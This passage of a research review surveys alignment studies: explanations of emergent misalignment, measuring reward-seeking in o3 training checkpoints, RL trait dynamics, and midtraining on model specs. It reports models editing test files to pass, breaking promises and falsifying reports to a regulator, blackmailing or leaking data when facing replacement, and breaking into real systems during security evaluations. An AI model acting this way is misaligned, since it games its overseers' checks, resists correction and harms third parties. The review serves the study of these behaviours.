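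$$\hat x_i=m+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big((x_i-m)\cdot u_j\big)\,u_j,$$

and calculated the cosine of the angle between $\hat x_i$ and $x_i$. A cosine of 1 means that the patterns of change in the training prompts fully account for the direction of the test prompt's shift.

With 128 directions, the cosine averaged about 0.7 to 0.9 for activations at the last word piece of the prompt, and it was higher for prompts with a larger projection fraction. At the network's middle layer, a curve fitted to this relation explained 84% of the variance in the cosine, compared with 3% when Zhang and colleagues projected the test prompts onto random directions. The relation was much weaker at the last layer (26%) and for activations averaged over the whole prompt (25% or less).

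The linear theory suggests why such a relation might exist. Consider a single layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$. A step of gradient descent changes $W$ by a sum of terms $g_na_n^\top$, one for each training example, where $a_n$ is the example's input and $g_n$ is the correction that training makes to the layer's output. The output for a new input $a$ then shifts by

$$\Delta W\,a=\sum_n g_n\,(a_n\cdot a).$$

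Fine-tuning shifts the output for each input by a combination of the same corrections $g_n$, each weighted by the input's overlap with the corresponding training input. The output therefore does not change for an input perpendicular to every training input.

The experiment does not establish that fine-tuned language models follow this rule. In the formula, overlap controls how far an output moves, but the cosine measures only the direction it moves. Training a deep network also changes many layers at once, so the inputs $a_n$ to the later layers change as well.

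The training method could also explain part of the similarity. Zhang and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions. The shifts that any one matrix causes must lie in those few directions, whatever the prompt. Comparison with random directions is also an easy test to pass, because language-model activations tend to vary mostly along a few directions for all kinds of text. The principal directions of unrelated prompts would be a stricter control. Both measures describe activations rather than behavior, and the distance study links closeness to behavior only through a fitted correlation.

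### Persona, erosion or a shared direction

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas that the model learned in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misconduct is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the activations of the misaligned models made them behave better.

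On this account, a model that has read many stories can imitate many characters, including ones who give terrible advice. Strengthening such a character lowers the training loss by making the bad examples more probable, but it also strengthens the character's other traits. Wang and colleagues found supporting evidence in reasoning models they had rewarded for wrong answers. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. The account also fits the Hitler experiment, where the facts had nothing in common except the person they described.

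A single uniform persona cannot fully explain these results, however. Wang and colleagues themselves found that different datasets led to different kinds of misconduct. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a wish for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. "Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical" compared fine-tuned models with models simply instructed to be evil. Misconduct decreased with distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models (average correlation −0.75), but was almost unrelated to distance in the instructed models (−0.08). This is evidence against a complete switch of character, but not against a persona that becomes more active in contexts resembling the training data.

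Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training, so the pretrained model's behavior returns. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: pretrained, instruction-tuned, and further trained on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code models gave similar, fairly high probabilities to an answer about wishing to kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-tuned model gave it a much lower one. In the deeper layers, the insecure-code model's activations also moved back toward the pretrained model's.

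Giordani also reports that insecure-code examples and their educational counterparts push the weights in different, often opposing directions, although the answers are identical. But he subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point almost the same way, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

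Theoretical work suggests that fine-tuning could erode safe conduct even when the new data seem unrelated to safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first updates may avoid the directions on which safe conduct depends, but the curvature of the loss bends later updates toward them. Under its assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

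Two findings are evidence against erosion as the main cause of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It became about as malicious as the ordinary version, although it had much less safety training to lose. Zhang and colleagues' scores also do not look like a return to the pretrained model. On one version of the question from the dissatisfied wife, the pretrained model averaged 68 for harmlessness and the insecure-code model 94. On one version of the question about quick money, the pretrained model averaged 96 and the insecure-code model 74. Across larger sets of questions, the scores of the two kinds of model had an average correlation of only 0.30.

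The third explanation is that different harmful behaviors share a direction in the activations, so training on one strengthens the others. Soligo and colleagues found very similar directions in models trained on different kinds of bad advice, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds that three of the five most important attention heads, the components that carry information between words, were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined.

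Fine-tuning on different narrow datasets does not always produce similar directions. "Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical" found a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its rate of misconduct from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model increased it to 15.3%.

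These explanations partly overlap, since a persona feature is a direction, and strengthening it may weaken the effects of safety training. The persona explanation has the best causal evidence, because changing the feature changes the model's behavior. But it does not predict which persona a dataset will strengthen or how broadly the behavior will change.

### Answer length and other surface properties

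In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust the phenomenon is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In the first experiments, the risky advice caused misconduct and about 40 safe examples largely removed it. A second round of risky advice did not bring it back, so the model seemed to have become resistant.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They also did not find the sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes that earlier work had linked to the onset of misconduct. They conclude that emergent misalignment may be less robust than existing demonstrations suggest.

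Their evidence mainly concerns recovery, since they reproduced the misconduct itself. It comes from one model and mostly from one dataset, and the test had only eight questions. Answer length also cannot explain the result of the most important control in the original study, because the educational and insecure datasets contained the same answers.

Independent evidence supports the broader warning about surface properties. "Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical" rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Such changes of format reduced the rate of misconduct by 52.5% on average. Part of this reduction may depend on how closely the training data resembles the test questions, which are mostly conversational. A change that looks superficial to a person may still alter which questions the data resembles.

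Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that most studies rely on a small set of questions, and that measured rates of misalignment vary with the choice of questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. In tests of eight models and 13 datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

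A model that almost never misbehaves on one set of prompts can still misbehave on others. *Conditional Misalignment* (2026) trained models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. All the mixtures tested with DeepSeek-V3.1 produced models that seemed well behaved on the standard questions. When an instruction about coding came before the same questions, misconduct appeared, and it increased with the share of insecure code in the training data.

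## Distinctions that reinforcement learning does not test: reward or intent, simulated or real

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, a grader scores each attempt. The grader is often automatic, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. The score depends on what the model produced, not on why the model produced it. As long as the grader rewards what users intend, a model that tries to do what users intend therefore earns the same score as a model that tries to do whatever the grader rewards.

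A reward-seeking model aims to do what it believes the grader rewards, regardless of what users or developers want. High reward alone is not evidence of reward-seeking, since the CoinRun agents earned plenty of reward, presumably without any concept of a grader.

### Why more training tasks do not expose reward-seeking

Moving the coin in a few levels reduced the reward CoinRun agents got from following their proxy, but this remedy fails against reward-seeking. Training rewards the grader's score, so if the grader and the user prefer different answers to a task, a reward-seeking model scores higher than one that follows the user's intent. Adding tasks can leave the two models with equal scores or favor the reward-seeking one, but it cannot favor the one that follows the user's intent.

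This argument assumes that the model can work out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 forum post about how reward-seeking might spread, adds the condition that training does not penalize the extra reasoning.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explain why it matters outside training whether a model seeks reward or follows its developers' intent. Training does not settle what a reward-seeker will do when nobody grades it. When the grader is flawed, a reward-seeker will produce what looks correct. It may also do well on safety tests for the same reason it does well in training, so developers learn less from a good result. If developers penalize misconduct in one setting, the model may learn only that graders penalize it there.

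Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that could lead a model to score as well in training as any other motive would. It also says it is far from certain that such motives will arise.

### Instilling conflicting beliefs

Models sometimes write about their graders while reasoning, but this is an unreliable measure of whether they seek reward. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. In at least some cases, they acted on the grader's supposed preference without mentioning the grader. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers is also an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. One model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would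 reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs with synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, papers and other documents set in a world where a false claim is true, then fine-tuned the model under study on them. The documents described what the grader or the users preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no behavior to imitate.

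Early attempts described only one party's preference, which made the results misleading. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns of a grader's preference may assume that users share it and follow it for the users' sake.

The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader prefers some feature, such as double quotation marks in code, and that another party prefers the alternative. A second copy learns the reverse. If the feature appears in a share $q_1$ of the first copy's answers and a share $q_2$ of the second copy's, the measure is

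$$\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}.$$

Each term is the logit of a share, the logarithm of its odds. A positive value means behavior followed the grader more than the other party. Differences in logits remain informative even when a feature is so common or so rare that its rate has little room to change.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above the users for the version trained to please users. Training had shifted that version's results toward the users, but the researchers think it was too weak to overcome the original model's lean toward the grader.

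### Grader against developer during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, copies of the model that OpenAI saved at successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not directly describe the released o3. The features were three coding-style choices with no right answer. The parties were the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws.

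As training went on, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, their preference for one party over the other changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and on a task that involved a promise, but mixed on two others that the researchers analyzed separately.

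The promise task also let them test something more serious than style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each broke its promise, with the gap that the formula gives for these rates:

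| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

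At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more salient. Comparing the two copies is therefore more informative than looking at either rate alone.

The trend might instead arise because later checkpoints absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found none that adequately accounts for the trend. The conflicts without the grader support this conclusion, since a general improvement in absorbing documents should have widened those gaps too. But they are little evidence against an improvement specific to facts about graders. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the grader's preference for single quotation marks but not the leadership's preference for double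 ones, so its choice of single marks is weak evidence about which party it would follow if it recalled both. In the published transcript from the promise task, by contrast, the model recalled both preferences and still broke its promise.

The evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. A model that becomes aware of its implanted beliefs might also suppress the behavior those beliefs were meant to reveal.

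An independent test used two models from Redwood Research, a safety organization, that had learned through reinforcement learning to pass programming tests by editing the test files, a trick the documents never mentioned. On one style feature, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheats. For Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that cheats. Here the reward distinguished between motives, because cheating earned more than honest work. Models can exploit such loopholes without instructions. In the four games of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), each with a built-in flaw, models often discovered how to use the flaw for reward.

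### How a trait spreads without a reward of its own

These experiments show that reward-seeking can grow during training, but not when it should be expected to. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an exact formula for the change in any trait of a model's answers. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer that shows the trait and 0 for one that does not, so that the average $T=\mathbb{E}[s]$ is the share of answers with the trait. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega$, and these factors average 1. The new share is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, and so

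$$\Delta T=\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

A trait spreads if a training step favors answers that have it, even if the reward doesn't depend on the trait. This effect is one term of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. A second term applies if researchers measure the trait in the model's activations, because a training step can change the activations that accompany an answer even when the answer stays the same.

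Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each training question came with a user's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Models trained with at least half of the suggestions correct followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing with the user was probably easier for such a small model than doing the arithmetic. The formula closely matched the measured change.

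The formula describes a step that has already happened, because computing $\omega$ requires the model from after the step. Predicting a future step also requires an assumption about how training changes the probabilities.

### Which of two equally rewarded strategies takes over

A 2026 post by the research organization Geodesic makes such an assumption. The model chooses strategy $i$ with probability $p_i=e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, and training moves the parameters $\theta_i$ uphill on the average reward $\bar r$:

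$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

A strategy gains more if it earns more than average, and also if the model already uses it often, because only strategies that the model tries can earn anything. Suppose two strategies earn the same reward $r$ and a third earns less. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}=(p_1-p_2)(r-\bar r),$$

which is positive whenever $p_1>p_2$. The strategy that starts out likelier pulls further ahead. For example, let two successful strategies start at 12% and 8%, with the model failing the other 80% of the time. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the first strategy has reached about 88.5% and the second only 10.5%, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.5 to more than 8.

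Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that started with equal probabilities could end with very different strategies, depending on which one the model tried early. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation. In this way, a random seed can decide between two solutions that earn the same reward.

Geodesic also applied the equation to motives. An aligned and a misaligned motive led to success on the training task equally often, but the misaligned one mostly led to failure outside training. The simulated runs started with different mixtures of the two motives and had identical success rates throughout training. Only the run in which the aligned motive started out more common did well outside training.

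A head start cannot permanently outweigh a difference in reward. If honest work solves 80% of tasks and cheating passes all of them, a model that starts out mostly honest can get better at honest work at first, but under the equation, enough training always leads it to cheat.

Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition, not as proof that language models behave this way. The results also depend on the form of the equation. If $\theta_i$ grew at the rate $r_i-\bar r$, without the factor $p_i$, the ratio between two equally rewarded strategies would never change. A trained model also doesn't have to settle on one strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, choosing among those it encountered in pretraining.

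### One strategy for a single task, another for all

Geodesic's model contains only one task. Suppose instead that a model trains on $N$ environments in equal proportion. In each, it can use a local strategy that works only there, use a general strategy that works everywhere, or fail. Both strategies earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. The local strategy has a separate parameter $\ell$ in each environment, while the general strategy has one parameter $g$ shared across all of them. Unlike in Geodesic's model, the parameter for failure is fixed, which simplifies the algebra and makes the final shares somewhat more lopsided but does not change which strategy wins in the long run.

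Practice in any environment strengthens the general strategy, but only one environment in $N$ strengthens a given local one. If $p_L$, $p_G$ and $p_F$ are the probabilities of the local strategy, the general strategy and failure, and all environments start alike, Geodesic's equation becomes

$$\frac{d\ell}{dt}=\frac1N\,p_L\,p_F,\qquad \frac{dg}{dt}=p_G\,p_F.$$

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that the quantity

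$$\frac{p_F}{p_L}-\frac1N\,\frac{p_F}{p_G}$$

stays constant during training. If it starts above zero, $p_F/p_L$ can never fall to zero. As failures disappear, the local strategy must then disappear with them, which leaves the general one. This happens if

$$N>\frac{p_L}{p_G}\quad\text{at the start of training.}$$

With a single environment, the condition reduces to Geodesic's result that the likelier strategy wins. With more environments, the general strategy can win from far behind. Let the model start with the local strategy 30% of the time and the general one 3% of the time, and let it train until it fails in only 1% of attempts:

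| Number of environments | Local strategy at the end | General strategy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 9% |
| 20 | 0.9% | 98.1% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 98.5% |

The outcome changes abruptly at ten environments, although the reward never favors either strategy.

The example assumes that practice with the general strategy carries over completely to other environments and that practice with local strategies does not carry over at all. If instead a fraction $c_G$ of the gain carries over for the general strategy and $c_L$ for local ones, the number $N$ in the condition becomes

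$$\frac{1+(N-1)c_G}{1+(N-1)c_L}.$$

If the two fractions are equal, this ratio is 1 regardless of the number of environments. With $c_G=0.5$ and $c_L=0.1$, it stays below 5, so adding more environments would not overcome the tenfold disadvantage in the table. Whether varied training favors a general strategy therefore depends on how much better that strategy transfers, which we cannot determine from the reward.

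*Physics of RL* develops a richer model, in which the general strategy is reasoning about reward. The simulated system has one skill level when it reasons about reward and another, local skill level when it doesn't, and both improve with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can take over if it starts out more effective and the local skill doesn't improve too fast, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments has an effect like faster learning. More environments can also make up for reward-seeking being rarer at the start, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The condition $N>p_L/p_G$ also gives a straight line on such a plot, because a general strategy that starts ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

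Readers of the post objected to parts of this model. One pointed out that it includes no penalty for learning a skill. Such a penalty would favor reward-seeking if it replaced many separate local skills, but count against it if it worked only on top of them. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, puts such arguments into a common framework. The framework, called Trait Selection Decomposition, divides the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure each one. The team checked it on several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, with total computation held fixed, more varied training favors strategies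 that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The $1/N$ in the example also comes from this fixed total, which leaves less practice for each environment as the number of environments grows.

### What varied training removes and what it leaves

The example suggests another reason varied training works against narrow substitutes for the intended goal, such as running to the end of a level. Even where these substitutes lose no reward, the agent practices them less than it practices a strategy that works everywhere.

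But "do what the user intends" and "do what the grader rewards" are both general strategies. Varied environments remove only their narrow competitors. If the two transfer equally well and earn equal reward, every environment strengthens both, and the comparison between them does not depend on $N$. Geodesic's result then applies again, and the dominant motive after reinforcement learning is the one that was more likely before it.

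Training can favor reward-seeking over following the user's intent when graders are flawed. A developer who adds hundreds of environments will probably add some in which a wrong answer scores well. The benefit of variety therefore depends on the accuracy of the graders in the added environments.

The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training fits this account but does not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single run and did not vary the number of environments. One could test it by training copies of one model for equally long, some on few environments and others on many, with equally accurate graders, and applying the contrastive measurement to each copy.

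Interventions on motives can also have unexpected effects. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) considers removing a model's general knowledge about graders, in the hope that it will be less inclined to seek high scores. Current models may follow automatic graders to the letter but try harder to understand what people mean, because they can tell the two situations apart. A model that could no longer tell them apart might follow people's instructions to the letter too. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but offers it as an example of how little anyone can yet predict.

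### When a real system looks like an exercise

Training may also not determine how a model acts when it can't be sure whether its surroundings are real. Reinforcement learning on computer-security tasks normally takes place in isolated test systems, where a break-in harms nobody. If no training task contains a real system, a model that treats every target as part of the exercise earns as much reward as a model that would stop if it found a real system. The cautious model may even earn less, since realistic test systems contain many details that look real and could make it stop.

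Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, 2026, in which its models broke into real outside systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic attributes the incidents to the models discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. The company judged this behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

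Training that never tested the distinction between simulated and real systems could explain such behavior, but so could other causes. The models had been told something false about their situation, and a model that trusts its instructions too much would make the same mistake however varied its training had been. A model that had learned to complete tasks regardless of the consequences might recognize a real system and carry on. More practice at recognizing real systems would not correct this, because the model would already recognize them but fail to act on the distinction.

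Incidents also lack a comparison group. Researchers cannot tell from four break-ins how often models in similar circumstances noticed the error and stopped, or what the same models would have done if they had not been told that everything was simulated. An experiment could independently vary what models are told and what evidence they see, using isolated systems that only appear real. To trace the behavior to training, researchers would also have to compare models that differ only in whether their training tasks ever rewarded stopping at a real system.

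## Shaping a model before alignment fine-tuning

When training leaves a direction open, a model's starting tendencies can decide the outcome, much as early goals persisted in the small maze agents. A developer could therefore try to settle the direction by changing those tendencies before alignment fine-tuning, the further training meant to make the model behave as intended. In 2026, several groups tried this with midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning.

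### Model spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that examples of good behavior underdetermine the principles behind it. In this method, developed at Anthropic, the developer first writes a model spec, a document that describes how the model should behave and why. A language model then writes a large and varied collection of synthetic documents that discuss the spec's content. The model under development trains on these documents by predicting the next word piece, much as it did on ordinary text. After that, it goes through alignment fine-tuning on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the spec describes.

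The conversations show the model what to do, and the documents supply the reasons. If several sets of reasons fit the same conversations, the choice of documents should determine which set the model adopts.

### The cheese experiment

Li and colleagues tested this with conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they value American things, or simply because they like cream cheese, and the conversations alone do not determine which reason applies.

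Li and colleagues wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper items in areas the conversations never mentioned, such as art, transportation and fashion. The other copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

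Documents that praise American products might by themselves make a model more pro-American. As a control, Li and colleagues gave other copies the documents and ordinary instruction training but no cheese conversations. On average over four random seeds, these copies showed the intended values less strongly than copies that received both the documents and the cheese conversations.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects more strictly when they repeated the experiment on six models. Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows a value, with the first sign in brackets marking whether it had the midtraining and the second whether it had the cheese conversations. They calculated the interaction

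$$T(+,+)-T(-,+)-T(+,-)+T(-,-).$$

This is the effect of midtraining on models fine-tuned on the cheese conversations, minus its effect on models that aren't. It is zero if the documents push the model toward a value by the same amount whatever the fine-tuning contains.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
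| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

Six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were compatible with zero. Baines and colleagues found strong evidence that documents shift values by themselves, but only weak evidence that they change what a model learns from the cheese. Their version only approximates the original because some data and scoring code were not public. They also used one seed per model.

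A linear model helps to interpret the interaction. Let the two features of a product be how affordable and how American it is, with cream cheese at $(1,1)$ and a target output of 1. Suppose midtraining's only effect is to raise the weight on affordability from 0 to 0.4. Fine-tuning on cheese then adds 0.3 to both weights, so the weight on affordability ends at 0.7, compared with 0.5 without midtraining. The interaction is $0.7-0.5-0.4+0=-0.2$, which is negative because the midtrained model starts closer to the target, so fine-tuning changes its weights less.

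Now suppose that midtraining leaves both weights at zero but doubles the scale of the affordability feature. After fine-tuning, affordability accounts for 80% of the preference instead of 50%, and the interaction is $0.8-0.5-0+0=0.3$. This is only an analogy, but if language models behave similarly, the positive interactions suggest that the documents made one explanation of the cheese preferences more salient, because a head start alone would not produce them.

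### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues also applied the method to agentic misalignment, in which an AI agent harms people or its employer to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee.

The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust ends-justify-the-means reasoning. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges without tools or threats of replacement, so the test was very different from the training data.

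The comparison method was fine-tuning alone, on examples that included written reasoning about the spec. Baines and colleagues later tested the released models again:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original test | Qwen2.5-32B, repeat | Qwen3-32B, original test | Qwen3-32B, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

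The repeat confirms a large advantage for midtraining in Qwen2.5. In Qwen3, fine-tuning alone had already removed most of the misconduct, and midtraining reduced it by only another 3 to 7 percentage points. In both models, midtraining followed by fine-tuning on examples without written reasoning also did better than fine-tuning alone on examples with reasoning.

Midtraining reduced the amount of fine-tuning data the models needed. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the midtraining documents at 41 million tokens. With midtraining, Qwen2.5 behaved about as well with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less when the examples lacked written reasoning and 10 times less when they included it. These figures come from one seed and do not count the 41 million tokens of documents. The method is most useful when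 good example conversations are scarcer than documents.

With enough examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone matched the other method in Qwen3, and both brought misconduct close to zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the advantage may disappear with very extensive reasoning training, but that finding out would take a harder test, since neither method had room to improve on this one.

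### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about whether a spec should mainly list explicit rules or should explain the values behind them. Detailed rules cover more cases, but a model that knows a rule's purpose might work out what to do when no rule applies. Midtraining lets researchers train otherwise identical models on different specs, so Li and colleagues could compare the two approaches experimentally.

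Three specs shared the same five rules. The first contained only the rules and what they require. The second added the reasons for each rule. The third instead divided each rule into many subrules until it was as long as the second. The amounts of midtraining and fine-tuning data were the same for all three specs.

Both additions reduced misconduct in the replacement test. They differed more in how often the model, in its reasoning, still reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With the bare rules, the rate was 20% in Qwen2.5 and 6% in Qwen3. Subrules lowered the rates to 12% and 2%, and reasons lowered them to 2% and 0%. The result favors adding reasons over adding an equal length of subrules, though only for one family of models and one type of situation.

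### Documents about well-behaved and misbehaving AIs

Earlier work used documents that describe what AI systems do without explaining a particular spec. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether the many descriptions of dangerous AI on the internet make models more likely to act that way. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision. The AI always chose well in one model's documents and always chose badly in the other's.

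Tice and colleagues then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. They had written thousands of training documents for each scenario in the first group and none for those in the second, which they based on textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning:

| Text about AI | Scenarios with related documents | Scenarios without |
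|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing text about AI, and the benefit extended to scenarios that the added documents did not cover. Bad examples had a small effect, which did not extend to those scenarios. After both models had the same fine-tuning on conversations and preferred answers, and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining preserved most of the benefit.

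The fine-tuning did not include reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the models were too weak to test as agents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment that addressed both limitations. Researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, roughly 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misbehaving AIs and a third on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and similar tasks, with no safety training.

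On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In seven chat tests that resembled the documents less, the two midtrained copies mostly scored alike. The copy trained on good examples did better than the copy trained on bad examples in a blackmail scenario, but worse in a test of concern for human well-being. In the agent tests, which included secret rule-breaking and impossible programming tasks, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

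In the chat tests, both midtrained copies did at least as well as the copy that skipped midtraining. OpenAI suggests that any documents about alignment, good or bad, may make the subject more salient. Documents about honesty may have had a similar effect on o3 in the promise experiment. But each condition had only one run, so some of the differences between OpenAI's copies may be due to chance.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

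OpenAI reproduced the direction of Tice's result on Tice's questions, but it did not try to replicate Li and colleagues' model spec midtraining. Li and colleagues' documents explain why the model itself should act in certain ways, while Tice's mostly describe how fictional AIs acted.

The later training differs even more. In model spec midtraining, the documents are meant to influence what a model learns from later examples of good conduct. OpenAI left out all such examples to measure the effect of the documents alone. In the notation of the cheese experiment, it compared $T(+,-)$ with $T(-,-)$. Li and colleagues also found that midtraining alone had a much smaller effect than midtraining and fine-tuning together. Their replacement test used Qwen models that had already learned to follow instructions, while OpenAI started from a pretrained model.

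*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic study, falls between the two. Its training data combined stories about admirable AIs with documents about Anthropic's constitution, the company's counterpart to a model spec. The rate of blackmail in a replacement scenario fell from 65% to 19%, although the fine-tuning that followed consisted of general conversations. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. But that training, unlike OpenAI's on mathematics and code, rewarded harmless behavior, so it may have reinforced what the documents taught.

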